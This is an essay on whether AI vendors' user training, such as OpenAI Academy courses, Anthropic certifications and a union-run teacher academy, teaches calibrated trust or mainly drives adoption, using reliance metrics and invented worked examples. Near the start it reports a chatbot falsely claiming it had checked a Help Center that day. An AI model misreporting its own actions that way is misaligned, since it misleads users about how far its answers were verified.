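# AI Companies Training Their Own Users: Does It Teach Calibrated Trust or Promote Adoption?

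## What vendor training is and what well-calibrated trust means

Vendor-supplied training is instruction in using an AI product that the company selling the product writes, pays for or delivers. It ranges from a few introductory screens for new users to supervised exams for consultants. Much of it is free, and Google reports that more than 1.6 million people have enrolled in a single one of its certificates on the course platform Coursera. The AI systems that trainees will use are often right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. Trainees need to accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones. Vendors have reasons to teach that skill, but they also have a reason to teach people simply to use the product more.

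AI Foundations is a free course from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI says in its help pages that the course takes 60 to 75 minutes and covers AI basics, clearer prompts, useful context, reviewing outputs and responsible use. To earn a badge, learners must score 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions. Anyone who fails can try again with a new random selection of questions.

Suppose the worker, who now has a badge, asks a chatbot what fees an online marketplace charges its sellers. A participant in the research behind *Safety Nudges* (2026), a system that shows users warnings about a chatbot's replies, did this. The chatbot gave exact commission rates and processing fees, with a worked example, and attributed them to the marketplace's Help Center. A warning then appeared that the figures could be out of date, so the participant asked whether they were current as of that day. The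 chatbot replied that it had checked the Help Center that day, and repeated the fees. It had no way to check, so that claim was false, though the fees may have been right.

The participant doubted the answer and followed up, roughly as a lesson on reviewing outputs would recommend, but they followed up with the same chatbot. They needed to know that asking a chatbot whether it is sure is no substitute for checking the marketplace's own page. A one-hour course has time to teach this, but could also leave it out.

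### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A shop worker trusts the chatbot if they believe its fee schedule, and relies on it if they set prices from that schedule.

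Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Both have caused harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

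Matching trust to a chatbot's overall accuracy is not enough, though. If a chatbot gets eight in ten of a worker's questions right, and the worker believes exactly that, they still don't know which two answers to check. Lee and See have two further terms that apply here. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole. A worker who has learned that the errors cluster in prices and recent changes knows which answers to check. Chatbots make such patterns hard to learn. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a tool which handles almost any subject gives an illusion of competence in all of them, and that fluent, confident wording makes its errors difficult to spot.

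Calibrated reliance, the behaviour that corresponds to calibrated trust, means accepting output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, as when a programmer uses generated code that contains a security hole. One well-studied source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other available evidence. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. A course that made students suspicious of everything would reduce over-reliance but waste most of the tool's value, so researchers compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

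Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but a person can have one without the other. For example, an analyst with ten minutes before a meeting might doubt a chatbot's summary of a forty-page report but present it anyway because there is no time to read the report. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the pressures that affect reliance independently of trust.

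This matters for judging training because a course might make people warier, as measured by a questionnaire, without changing what they do under a deadline. Rising use of a product is weak evidence that people trust it more, and no evidence that they trust it for the right tasks.

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend training operators on how reliable the system is likely to be, how it works, what its makers intended it for, and how its performance changes with the situation. They had some evidence for this. Training helped air traffic controllers match their trust more closely to how reliable their decision aids were in different situations. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was imperfect divided their attention more sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. But those were narrow systems whose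 reliability someone could measure and state. There is no single reliability figure to teach for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and that its maker keeps updating.

### Four kinds of vendor training

In-product onboarding is what users see when they first encounter a product or a new feature. A current example is the powerup command in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Typing it starts interactive lessons with animated demonstrations inside the tool. Anthropic explains in *Week 14* (2026), its release notes from around the start of April, that new features arrive so often that users miss ones that would have changed how they work. The lessons therefore aim to show users what the product can do.

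That is typical of onboarding. In its design guidelines, *Onboarding*, Microsoft tells its product teams to make such material optional and relevant to the task at hand, and to lead with the benefit to the user. This format leaves little room to discuss failure. It may still have a lasting effect on trust, because Lee and See report that people continue to distrust and avoid a system that starts out unreliable, even after it improves. For Microsoft's *Designing the first five minutes*, researchers watched sales staff try out an AI agent that writes and sends sales emails, and concluded that a product should deliver an "aha moment" before it asks for any tedious set-up. This is sensible for the vendor, but a demonstration chosen because it works well is a skewed sample of how the product performs. Onboarding can also calibrate trust in the strict sense, by correcting false beliefs about capability.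 In the same research, sales staff wrongly assumed that the agent could pull information from the web, and the designers' remedy was to show early on which tasks it was built for.

Self-paced courses are longer, and users take them separately from their daily use of the product. OpenAI Academy, which hosts AI Foundations, offers fourteen, lasting from half an hour to three hours. They are free to anyone with a ChatGPT account, and most focus on a particular OpenAI product. OpenAI says the badges "are not certifications".

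A certificate shows that someone has a skill, or has at least completed a programme, and employers may act on it. Anthropic's certifications are demanding. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes supervised exams with identity checks, and reports that more than 36,000 consultants have passed one since March 2026. The certificates also have a commercial use, since a consulting firm needs 1,000 certified staff, 100 customers and 15 public customer endorsements to reach the top tier of Anthropic's partner network. Google's AI Professional Certificate is much less demanding, takes about eight hours and is aimed at a general audience. In *Practical AI skills for everyone*, Gevelber (2026), the head of Google's training programme, promises every participant three free months of Google AI Pro, a paid service, arguing that people learn AI best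 by practising with it. That is probably true, but the offer also serves as a free trial.

Vendors also fund programmes that other bodies deliver. One example is the National Academy for AI Instruction, run by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large US union. The *National Academy for AI Instruction* page on Share My Lesson, the union's site for classroom materials, advertises free AI training "built by teachers". *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile article from the partisan World Socialist Web Site, identifies Microsoft as a funder of the academy and treats this as proof that the union has sold out.

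The union's dealings with vendors are more mixed than that. In September AFT (2026) announced legally enforceable safety and privacy protections for schools that it had negotiated with Microsoft over several months. In November AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency. An intermediary like this can bargain with a vendor in ways a single learner cannot. But it also has an interest in keeping its sponsor, and teachers may trust its courses more than they would trust the same lessons under a company's logo.

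These categories overlap. OpenAI has an app that lets invited business and education customers take Coursera courses and earn credentials without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI chose to start its course for schoolteachers on Coursera and planned to bring the lessons into ChatGPT later. When the lessons and exam are inside the product, learning about the tool is harder to separate from using it more.

### Why the teacher has a conflict of interest

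In all four kinds of training, whoever pays for the teaching gains if the learner later uses more of the product. People in medicine have thought longest about such arrangements, because drug and device companies have paid for so much of doctors' education. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, from a 2009 report on medicine's ties to industry, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of medical education. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, as a company's interest in making money is.

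On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the money has influenced anyone. Pointing it out therefore neither shows that a given course is slanted nor accuses the people who wrote it, and their good intentions don't remove it. The committee behind the report drew on social science research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence. It also responded to professionals who ask critics to judge their work and ignore their finances. Most people affected by the work can't judge it, the committee said, and those who can may not manage to do so until the damage is done. Beginners in an AI course fit that description well, since they would need to know what the course should teach them before they could judge it.

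The medical comparison is limited because doctors owe their patients a professional duty that a software company does not automatically owe its customers, and people don't expect a sales brochure to be impartial. The comparison gets stronger as the vendor acts more like a teacher, introducing newcomers to the basics of AI, grading them and issuing credentials that employers treat as evidence of skill.

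The conflict also affects some lessons more than others. Showing a sceptical user that the tool handles a task well helps both the user and the vendor. Teaching people to check answers takes more of their time and makes the product look a little less impressive, but it may keep them as customers. Vendors have the least reason to teach that for some tasks the learner should not use the product at all.

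### What vendors know and what they earn

There is a serious case for leaving the teaching to vendors. They see more of their products' failures, in testing and in use, than any outsider can. Announcing AI Foundations and two other courses, OpenAI (2026) says its research, product, safety and deployment teams shaped the curriculum, and promises to update it as the models change. An independent teacher would always be catching up with those changes. Vendors also stand to lose customers who are misled by their products. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up, and no company wants to be associated with a story like that. Vendors can also be honest about faults without necessarily losing users, since research that Lee and See reviewed found that people will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand.

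However, customers harmed by a chatbot's errors put pressure on the vendor only if they notice the harm. A shop that prices its goods from an outdated fee schedule supplied by a chatbot may lose a little on every sale for months and never connect the loss to the chatbot. The vendor then hears no complaint and loses no account. The finding about known faults also applies imperfectly to chatbots, because it concerned faults that operators could anticipate. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurts trust more than a large but constant one, and a chatbot's errors are closer to the unpredictable kind.

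Vendors know their products, but their income grows with subscriptions and use. OpenAI filed its announcement of the courses under "AI Adoption", called learning "part of deployment" and closed by inviting organisations to contact its sales team. In a guide for employers who roll out the courses, OpenAI (2026) lists completion and adoption among five signals to track, but warns against treating a change in usage as proof that the courses caused it. The guide also suggests that learners explain where a task needs human review. None of the five signals measures how often learners catch a wrong answer, so employers cannot tell from them whether staff have learned to judge the tool or only to use it.

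## Measuring whether users rely on AI appropriately

A chatbot's answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Two of the four possible outcomes are failures. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one.

Two rates show whether a user relies on AI appropriately: a, the share of the AI's right answers the user accepts, and b, the share of its wrong answers the user accepts. Discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, is a − b. It equals 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin. A course that gets people to accept 95% of right answers may therefore have taught them nothing about judging output, because they may accept 95% of wrong answers too.

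### A worked example

How much discrimination matters depends on how good the AI is and how well the user manages without it. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Let h be the probability that a user who rejects the AI's answer then finds the right one, by looking it up or working it out. The user's accuracy is:

Accuracy = p·a + p(1 − a)h + (1 − p)(1 − b)h

The three terms cover the three ways a user can end up with a right answer: accepting a right answer, rejecting a right answer but reaching it independently, or rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. The formula leaves out the time that checking takes, and it assumes that users are equally likely to find the right answer after rejecting a right answer as after rejecting a wrong one.

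The figures below are invented and use h = 0.6. "Adoption-style training" here means training that encourages people to use the tool and accept its output. "Calibration training" teaches them which answers to doubt.

| | a | b | a − b | Accuracy if p = 0.9 | Accuracy if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 82.8% | 62.0% |
| Adoption-style training | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 89.1% | 53.5% |
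| Calibration training | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 91.2% | 72.0% |

When the AI is right nine times in ten, adoption-style training looks like a success to an employer who checks only the quality of the finished work. It raises accuracy by 6.3 points, three-quarters of the gain from calibration training. But it also cuts users' discrimination between right and wrong answers by two-thirds, and out of every 100 answers they accept 8.5 wrong ones, up from 4. Accuracy still rises because untrained users rejected many right answers and often replaced them with wrong ones of their own.

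When the AI is right only half the time, the same adoption-style training lowers users' accuracy from 62.0% to 53.5%, below the 60% they would get by ignoring the AI. The training raises a, the share of the AI's right answers that users accept, by 0.25. Each extra right answer accepted removes a 40% chance of error, so accuracy rises by 0.10 on questions the AI gets right. The training also raises b, the share of wrong answers that users accept, by 0.45. Each extra wrong answer accepted removes a 60% chance of being right, so accuracy falls by 0.27 on questions the AI gets wrong. Overall accuracy therefore improves only when p, the share of questions the AI gets right, is above 0.27/0.37, or about 73%.

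If training only makes people more accepting, so that a and b both rise by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d(p − h). Accepting more answers indiscriminately therefore improves accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the user's fallback. A vendor whose product is much better than its customers at some task can fairly claim this benefit.

Course designers can easily forget the fallback, but it also affects accuracy. Suppose training leaves a and b at their untrained values but teaches people where to look when they have doubts, raising h from 0.6 to 0.9. At p = 0.9, accuracy would be 92.7%, slightly higher than with calibration training.

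### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, separates two things that can change a and b. One is how well a person distinguishes right output from wrong. The other is their general readiness to accept. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, then used it to model advice-taking. They treat a as the hit rate and b as the false-alarm rate, and calculate:

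d′ = z(a) − z(b) and c = −½[z(a) + z(b)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means greater readiness to accept.

In the invented example, d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14 for untrained users, 0.61 and −1.34 after adoption-style training, and 2.12 and −0.22 after calibration training. Adoption-style training mostly made people readier to accept answers and only slightly reduced their skill. A user whose d′ stayed at 0.78 while a rose to 0.95 would accept about 81% of wrong answers, and a − b would still shrink to 0.14. So when a − b falls, people may have stopped using the judgement they have rather than become worse judges. They accept wrong answers either way, but the remedy might differ.

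Real users often accept too little AI advice, and they are also poor at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so rejecting its advice this often led to many avoidable errors. In one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more advice on this task would have helped a great deal, even if people got no better at telling when the AI was right. These systems mostly gave a verdict on a single case, a much simpler output than a chatbot's essay, but the result suggests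 that not every user trusts AI too much.

A widely used pair of measures of appropriate reliance comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They argue that simple acceptance rates mix up two situations. A person who "accepts" a right answer may have been persuaded by the AI, or may have thought the same thing all along. Their method therefore asks for the person's own answer first, shows the AI's advice, and then lets the person revise. It yields two scores:

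- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In a yes-or-no task, relative AI reliance is a and relative self-reliance is 1 − b, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagree.

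Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI's advice came without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because people still switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, nearly as often as to right advice. Discrimination was about 1.5 percentage points, and people mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the AI advised. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, discrimination rose to about 8 points, mainly because people accepted more right advice.

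It can be misleading to look only at how often people switch to right advice or only at how often they hold out against wrong advice, and so can adding the two scores together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer case, in which explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to hold out against wrong advice.

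*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and not otherwise, judges people with hindsight. Accepting an answer that is very probably right, and shows no sign of being wrong, is sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the invented example, adoption-style training reduces reliance loss when the AI is accurate. Reducing discrimination loss requires people to judge individual answers better.

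### Chatbots are harder to score

All these measures suit an AI that gives one verdict on one case. But a chatbot's answer may contain twenty claims, and the user may keep twelve, rewrite five and drop three. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliance may also build up over a conversation, with early suggestions shaping what the user asks next.

Users often have no first answer to compare with their final one. Students, for example, may ask a chatbot how to solve a problem before they have a solution of their own. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by coding 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT for whether the chatbot was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This method works for quizzes with an answer key, but it can't show what the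 student would have done alone.

Appropriate reliance is even harder to measure in writing tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's texts resembled an AI suggestion they had seen. This overlap shows the AI's influence but not over-reliance, because the suggestions were accurate and following them was not a mistake. To detect over-reliance in open-ended work, researchers have to know which of the AI's statements are false and check whether they remain in the final text.

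### What better models change

The more accurate a model is, the more worthwhile it is to accept its answers. With the invented figures, adoption-style training outperforms even calibration training once p passes about 95%, because its graduates reject slightly fewer right answers and there are few wrong ones to catch. Users also have less reason to check. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard signal detection formula for how suspicious a checker should be, based on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the odds that an answer is right rise from 9:1 to 99:1. To justify the same degree of suspicion, the value of catching an error relative to that of leaving a right answer alone would have to be eleven times as high.

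On the other hand, the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable systems produce more convincing output, even when it is wrong. That would push b up as p rises. The net effect could still be good. If a model goes from 90% to 98% accuracy while b doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of wrong answers that users accept falls from 40 in every 1,000 to 16. But the improvement depends on people using the model for the same things. If they start giving it work where a mistake does ten times as much harm, the 16 errors may do more damage than the 40 did.

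A chatbot's errors can also stay clustered in particular topics as its average accuracy improves. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time overall might be right only half the time about a small retailer's current prices. Training that makes people more willing to accept its answers on every topic would help them with most questions but, on the invented figures, would lower their accuracy on the prices from 62.0% to 53.5%. An evaluation that averaged over all their questions would probably hide this drop. As models improve, knowing where errors cluster may therefore become more important than spotting individual bad answers.

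### Why the usual figures cannot reveal calibration

Usage data record something close to overall acceptance, which is p·a + (1 − p)b. In the invented example with p = 0.9, untrained users accept 67% of all answers. Calibration training raises this to 83% and adoption-style training raises it to 94%, so ranking the courses by usage would put the worse one first. With p = 0.5, calibration training leaves overall acceptance at 55%, because users accept more right answers and reject the same number of additional wrong ones. A manager looking at usage would conclude that the course had done nothing, although accuracy had risen by ten points.

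User satisfaction can fall even as over-reliance decreases. Welzel and Vincent note that interface features designed to make people stop and think have reduced over-reliance, but often made users like the system less. A course that made people check AI output more might get lower ratings for the same reason. Trust ratings can also stay nearly the same when reliance changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance by nine points, while average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

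In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on AI correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations. But that frequency measures acceptance, and it would also rise if people accepted more wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

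Self-rated confidence can also mislead because people who can't judge an AI's output may not realize that they can't. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links an illusion of competence to poorer reliance on AI. Confidence ratings become useful when evaluators compare them with actual accuracy, for instance by checking whether people who are 90% sure are right nine times in ten. A course feedback form that asks "Do you feel more confident using AI?" doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't measure whether users' judgements are correct.

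Completion counts show only that people finished the training. A quiz is better because it tests knowledge, but someone can correctly answer that chatbots invent sources and later paste an invented source into a report. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which tested performance.

### The least a test of a course needs

A test that can reveal calibration needs seeded errors, a comparison group and a delayed retest.

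Seeded errors are mistakes that testers plant in the AI's output so that they know where the errors are. They are the only practical option with a good model. If the model is right 98% of the time, a trainee would have to judge about 1,000 unaltered answers to see 20 wrong ones. Right answers matter just as much, because a trainee who flags everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones, and counting it as a failure when someone changes a true statement. Testers can then measure both rates, a from the true statements and b from the false ones. This works on long texts because they can score each statement separately.

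Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, and their evidence comes from simulated candidates, but some of their practical findings are still useful. When they told a model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which would have alerted the candidate, so they used code to insert the errors after the model had replied. They also found that the model corrected every planted error when given both the draft and the source document, so a trainee could pass by pasting both into the chatbot. That might be a good way to check a draft at work, but a test that allows it won't show whether the trainee can judge an answer when there is no source to paste.

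Seeding distorts results by making errors unusually common. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong. People who often see errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so testers should keep most of the material correct where they can. They should also report a and b separately, then use the product's real accuracy on the trainees' own tasks to estimate the course's effect on their work. Individual scores will be rough, because a test with five planted errors can only be scored in steps of 20 percentage points, but averages over a large group can still show whether the course worked.

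The comparison group should be similar people who have not taken the course, ideally chosen at random, because volunteers for an AI course are likely to differ from colleagues who didn't sign up. Comparing scores from before and after the course isn't enough, because trainees also gain experience with the tool in the meantime and the vendor may have changed the model. Ideally, the comparison group would also spend as many hours using the product as the trainees spend on the course. Otherwise, what people learn from ordinary practice might be attributed to the course.

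A delayed retest is necessary because people who have just had a lesson about AI errors watch for them, and weeks of mostly correct answers may make them less alert. Peh and colleagues mention a parallel from school testing, where experiments found that students scored higher with an open book at first but no higher on a later test. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. The retest needs fresh material, since trainees may remember the planted errors, and it should give both groups the same version of the model. Testers would learn most by slipping errors into ordinary work, with the employer's agreement, and catching them before they did any harm. Trainees who know they are being tested on errors will look for them, so an announced test can't show whether they do the same in their daily work.

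## Why AI companies train users and how they count success

Vendors could run such a test more easily than anyone else, because they control both the lessons and the model. But most of the training figures they and their partners publish are counts of people reached and courses finished. Commercial aims can lead to this choice of figures without anyone lying.

A hypothetical team at a vendor has to write a one-hour course on using a chatbot with contracts. The customer adoption budget pays for it, and the target is 100,000 completions by the end of the year. In the draft's first exercise, the chatbot summarises a forty-page lease in seconds. In the second, its summary leaves out a break clause, and learners have to find the omission by reading the lease, which takes twenty minutes. Both exercises accurately show what the product does. After a month, completions are below target, and the team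 sees that a third of learners quit during the second exercise. It replaces that exercise with a slide advising people to review important outputs, and completions recover.

Learners no longer practise finding an omission in the revised course, although every sentence in it is accurate and the slide gives good advice. If the team had also counted how many learners could spot a missing clause, it would have seen how much the change had weakened that skill.

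### What OpenAI asks its customers to count

OpenAI's documents include examples of several of these steps. In a June 2026 announcement, OpenAI called learning "part of deployment" and said its Academy would help customers "shorten the distance between deployment and value". Organisations can ask their OpenAI account team for reports on their staff. OpenAI says these reports cover participation and course completion.

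In its guide for employers, OpenAI tells them to connect the courses to a clear goal. Its examples are preparing new employees to use AI, improving everyday work, developing technical skills and supporting an existing adoption or leadership programme. Catching more of the AI's mistakes could count as improving everyday work, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. The guide includes a template for a summary after 8 to 12 weeks, with spaces for the audience reached, completions, examples of what people applied and what was difficult.

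How employers respond to disappointing numbers matters more than the template. OpenAI suggests inviting some groups again, giving hands-on help to teams that could use it and looking for obstacles such as poor access, low confidence or a heavy workload. Suppose an accounts team takes the course, finds that the chatbot often misreads its invoices and sensibly stops using it for them. That team looks the same on a usage report as one that never understood the lessons, so a manager following the guide might invite it again.

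OpenAI does encourage judgement by having learners explain where a task needs human review and suggesting that teachers and students show how they checked a result. But it treats these examples as material for discussion and says employers should not require them for course completion. In June, learners got a certificate for finishing without taking a test, but the company has since raised its standard and requires a test for a badge. One of its courses for developers also teaches them to build representative evaluations of AI applications and diagnose the failures. An employer could test staff in much the same way, with a sample of real tasks and known errors, but the guide doesn't include this suggestion.

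OpenAI's workshops for schoolteachers show the choice of examples most clearly. In *Helping K–12 educators build practical AI skills* (2026), OpenAI announced them as a partnership with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and promised to help teachers "move from curiosity to practical use". According to OpenAI's *AI Skills Jam for K-12 Educators* (2026), participants learn to use ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming agent, for work such as lesson planning and writing to parents. They leave with at least one ready-to-use workflow, prompt or classroom idea, according to OpenAI's newsletter *The Edu Prompt*.

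The newsletter also describes small cards that teachers have been making to share with each other. Each card gives an idea, the prompt and how it helps. The cards are a good way to spread useful tricks, but they have no place to record how a prompt goes wrong. A teacher whose prompt produced a reading passage with invented facts has nothing to put on a card, so colleagues see only successes, even if nobody has hidden the failures.

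*Learning Never Stops* (2026), OpenAI's report on how students use ChatGPT, cautions that its estimates describe "patterns of use, not learning outcomes". It adds that OpenAI can't yet tell how often homework conversations are productive practice and how often they are a search for a quick answer. The same caution applies to a count of teachers who went home with a new prompt.

### Teaching through a teachers' union

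Teachers are more likely to listen to their union than to a software company about the company's own software. The National Academy for AI Instruction, which the teachers' union AFT launched in July 2025, is receiving about $23 million from AI vendors over five years. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. Anthropic's sum covers only the first year, according to the CBS News article *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*.

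The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States. Its budget comes to $57.50 per teacher, which also has to cover a building in New York. That is enough for a workshop or an online course, but hardly for the repeated practice and later retesting that would show whether teachers had learned to judge AI answers. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) promises "measurable impact", but the only outcome it quantifies is the number of teachers the academy will reach. OpenAI also offers teachers and course developers priority access to its technology, credits for building their own tools and help with integrating AI into the academy's learning platform. These gifts make its products the easy choice for anyone writing a lesson, regardless of what the contract says about content.

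On paper, the vendors have no control over the content. Gecker reports that educators design and lead the training, that it must include tools from several companies, and that the union owns the materials. In Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?*, the union's research director, Rob Weil, says that developers can't work with the academy unless they accept this neutrality between tools. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. Weingarten has an interest in saying so, but her praise is more believable because she complained in the same briefing that the companies were slow to accept the union's privacy standards.

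Trainers can treat every vendor fairly and still assume that teachers should use AI. Neutrality between tools stops Microsoft from using the academy to steer teachers away from Google, but all three funders still gain if teachers who use no AI start to use some. At a three-hour workshop that Gecker attended in San Antonio, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with five different tools, including one from Google, which had not paid for the academy. The trainer told them that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world." One teacher called what she saw "amazing" and planned to make illustrated flashcards. The union's training also covers safety and privacy, and a news report can't convey everything that happened in the room.

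Critics quoted by Route Fifty disagree about how much this matters. Audrey Watters, a writer on educational technology, called the academy "a storefront". Zarek Drozda, who runs a coalition for teaching data science, welcomed the companies' money but worried that lessons would cover only how to use the tools. He wanted teachers to learn "when and why the tool might be wrong". Microsoft replied that the project "isn't about Microsoft's technology" and that it wanted to make AI accessible to everyone. Microsoft may be sincere, but a company with a large market share benefits when the market grows.

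The union's California affiliate objected for a different reason. Its October 2025 resolution opposed taking the money because it undermines members who want to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms (CFT, 2025). Union bodies in Los Angeles and San Francisco had passed similar resolutions in September. Their complaint concerns the possibility that a school might do better without the product, which is the lesson vendors have the least reason to fund.

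AFT has defended the arrangement from the start. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), the union says it is working with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust", because otherwise others would decide how schools use AI. Weingarten has also said that nobody else offered to help pay. The union's later actions suggest that the money did not silence it. Its plan of May 2026 would ban AI tools for pupils in elementary schools, bar children under 16 from companion chatbots and tax the large technology companies. Delegates adopted the plan in July, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). In June Weingarten said that the academy should be neither a "cheerleader" nor a "detractor" of AI, according to Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* Yet the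 May plan also asks the federal government to develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers, which suggests that the union would prefer public money if it could get it.

AFT's clearest success is the set of rules that Microsoft and then Anthropic accepted in autumn 2026. Education Week (2026) describes the Microsoft version as a 30-page agreement between the company and the academy. The text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), lets any school district ask for the same terms. Merod (2026) reports in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* that districts could add these terms to their contracts from 1 November. Weingarten told Fortune (2026) in September that OpenAI had also expressed willingness to make such an agreement.

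According to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, the standard's ten principles include a ban on training models with students' or teachers' data, a ban on chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and a duty to report data breaches within 72 hours. Districts can end a contract and seek damages if a company breaks the rules. About two dozen districts had expressed interest in Microsoft's version by early December. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it doesn't address how AI affects children's learning. That seems harsh on the privacy terms, which districts can enforce. But these protections cover how companies handle data and design chatbots, not whether a teacher who has been through the academy can spot a false statement in an AI-generated worksheet.

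### A national programme that counts completions

In June 2025, the British government announced AI Skills Boost, a joint programme with industry that aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. The UK government's explainer *AI Skills Boost* (2026) reports 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026, based on data from the programme's partners. The eleven partners include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell AI products.

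The million is hard to interpret. The target counts workers, while the progress figure counts courses, so someone who finishes four courses adds four to the total. The figure covers courses from introductory lessons to machine learning engineering and includes the partners' own employees, many of whom might have taken the courses anyway. Figures for each partner or course would clear up some of this, but the government says it can't share them because they are commercially sensitive. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a typical completion was a short video or several weeks of study.

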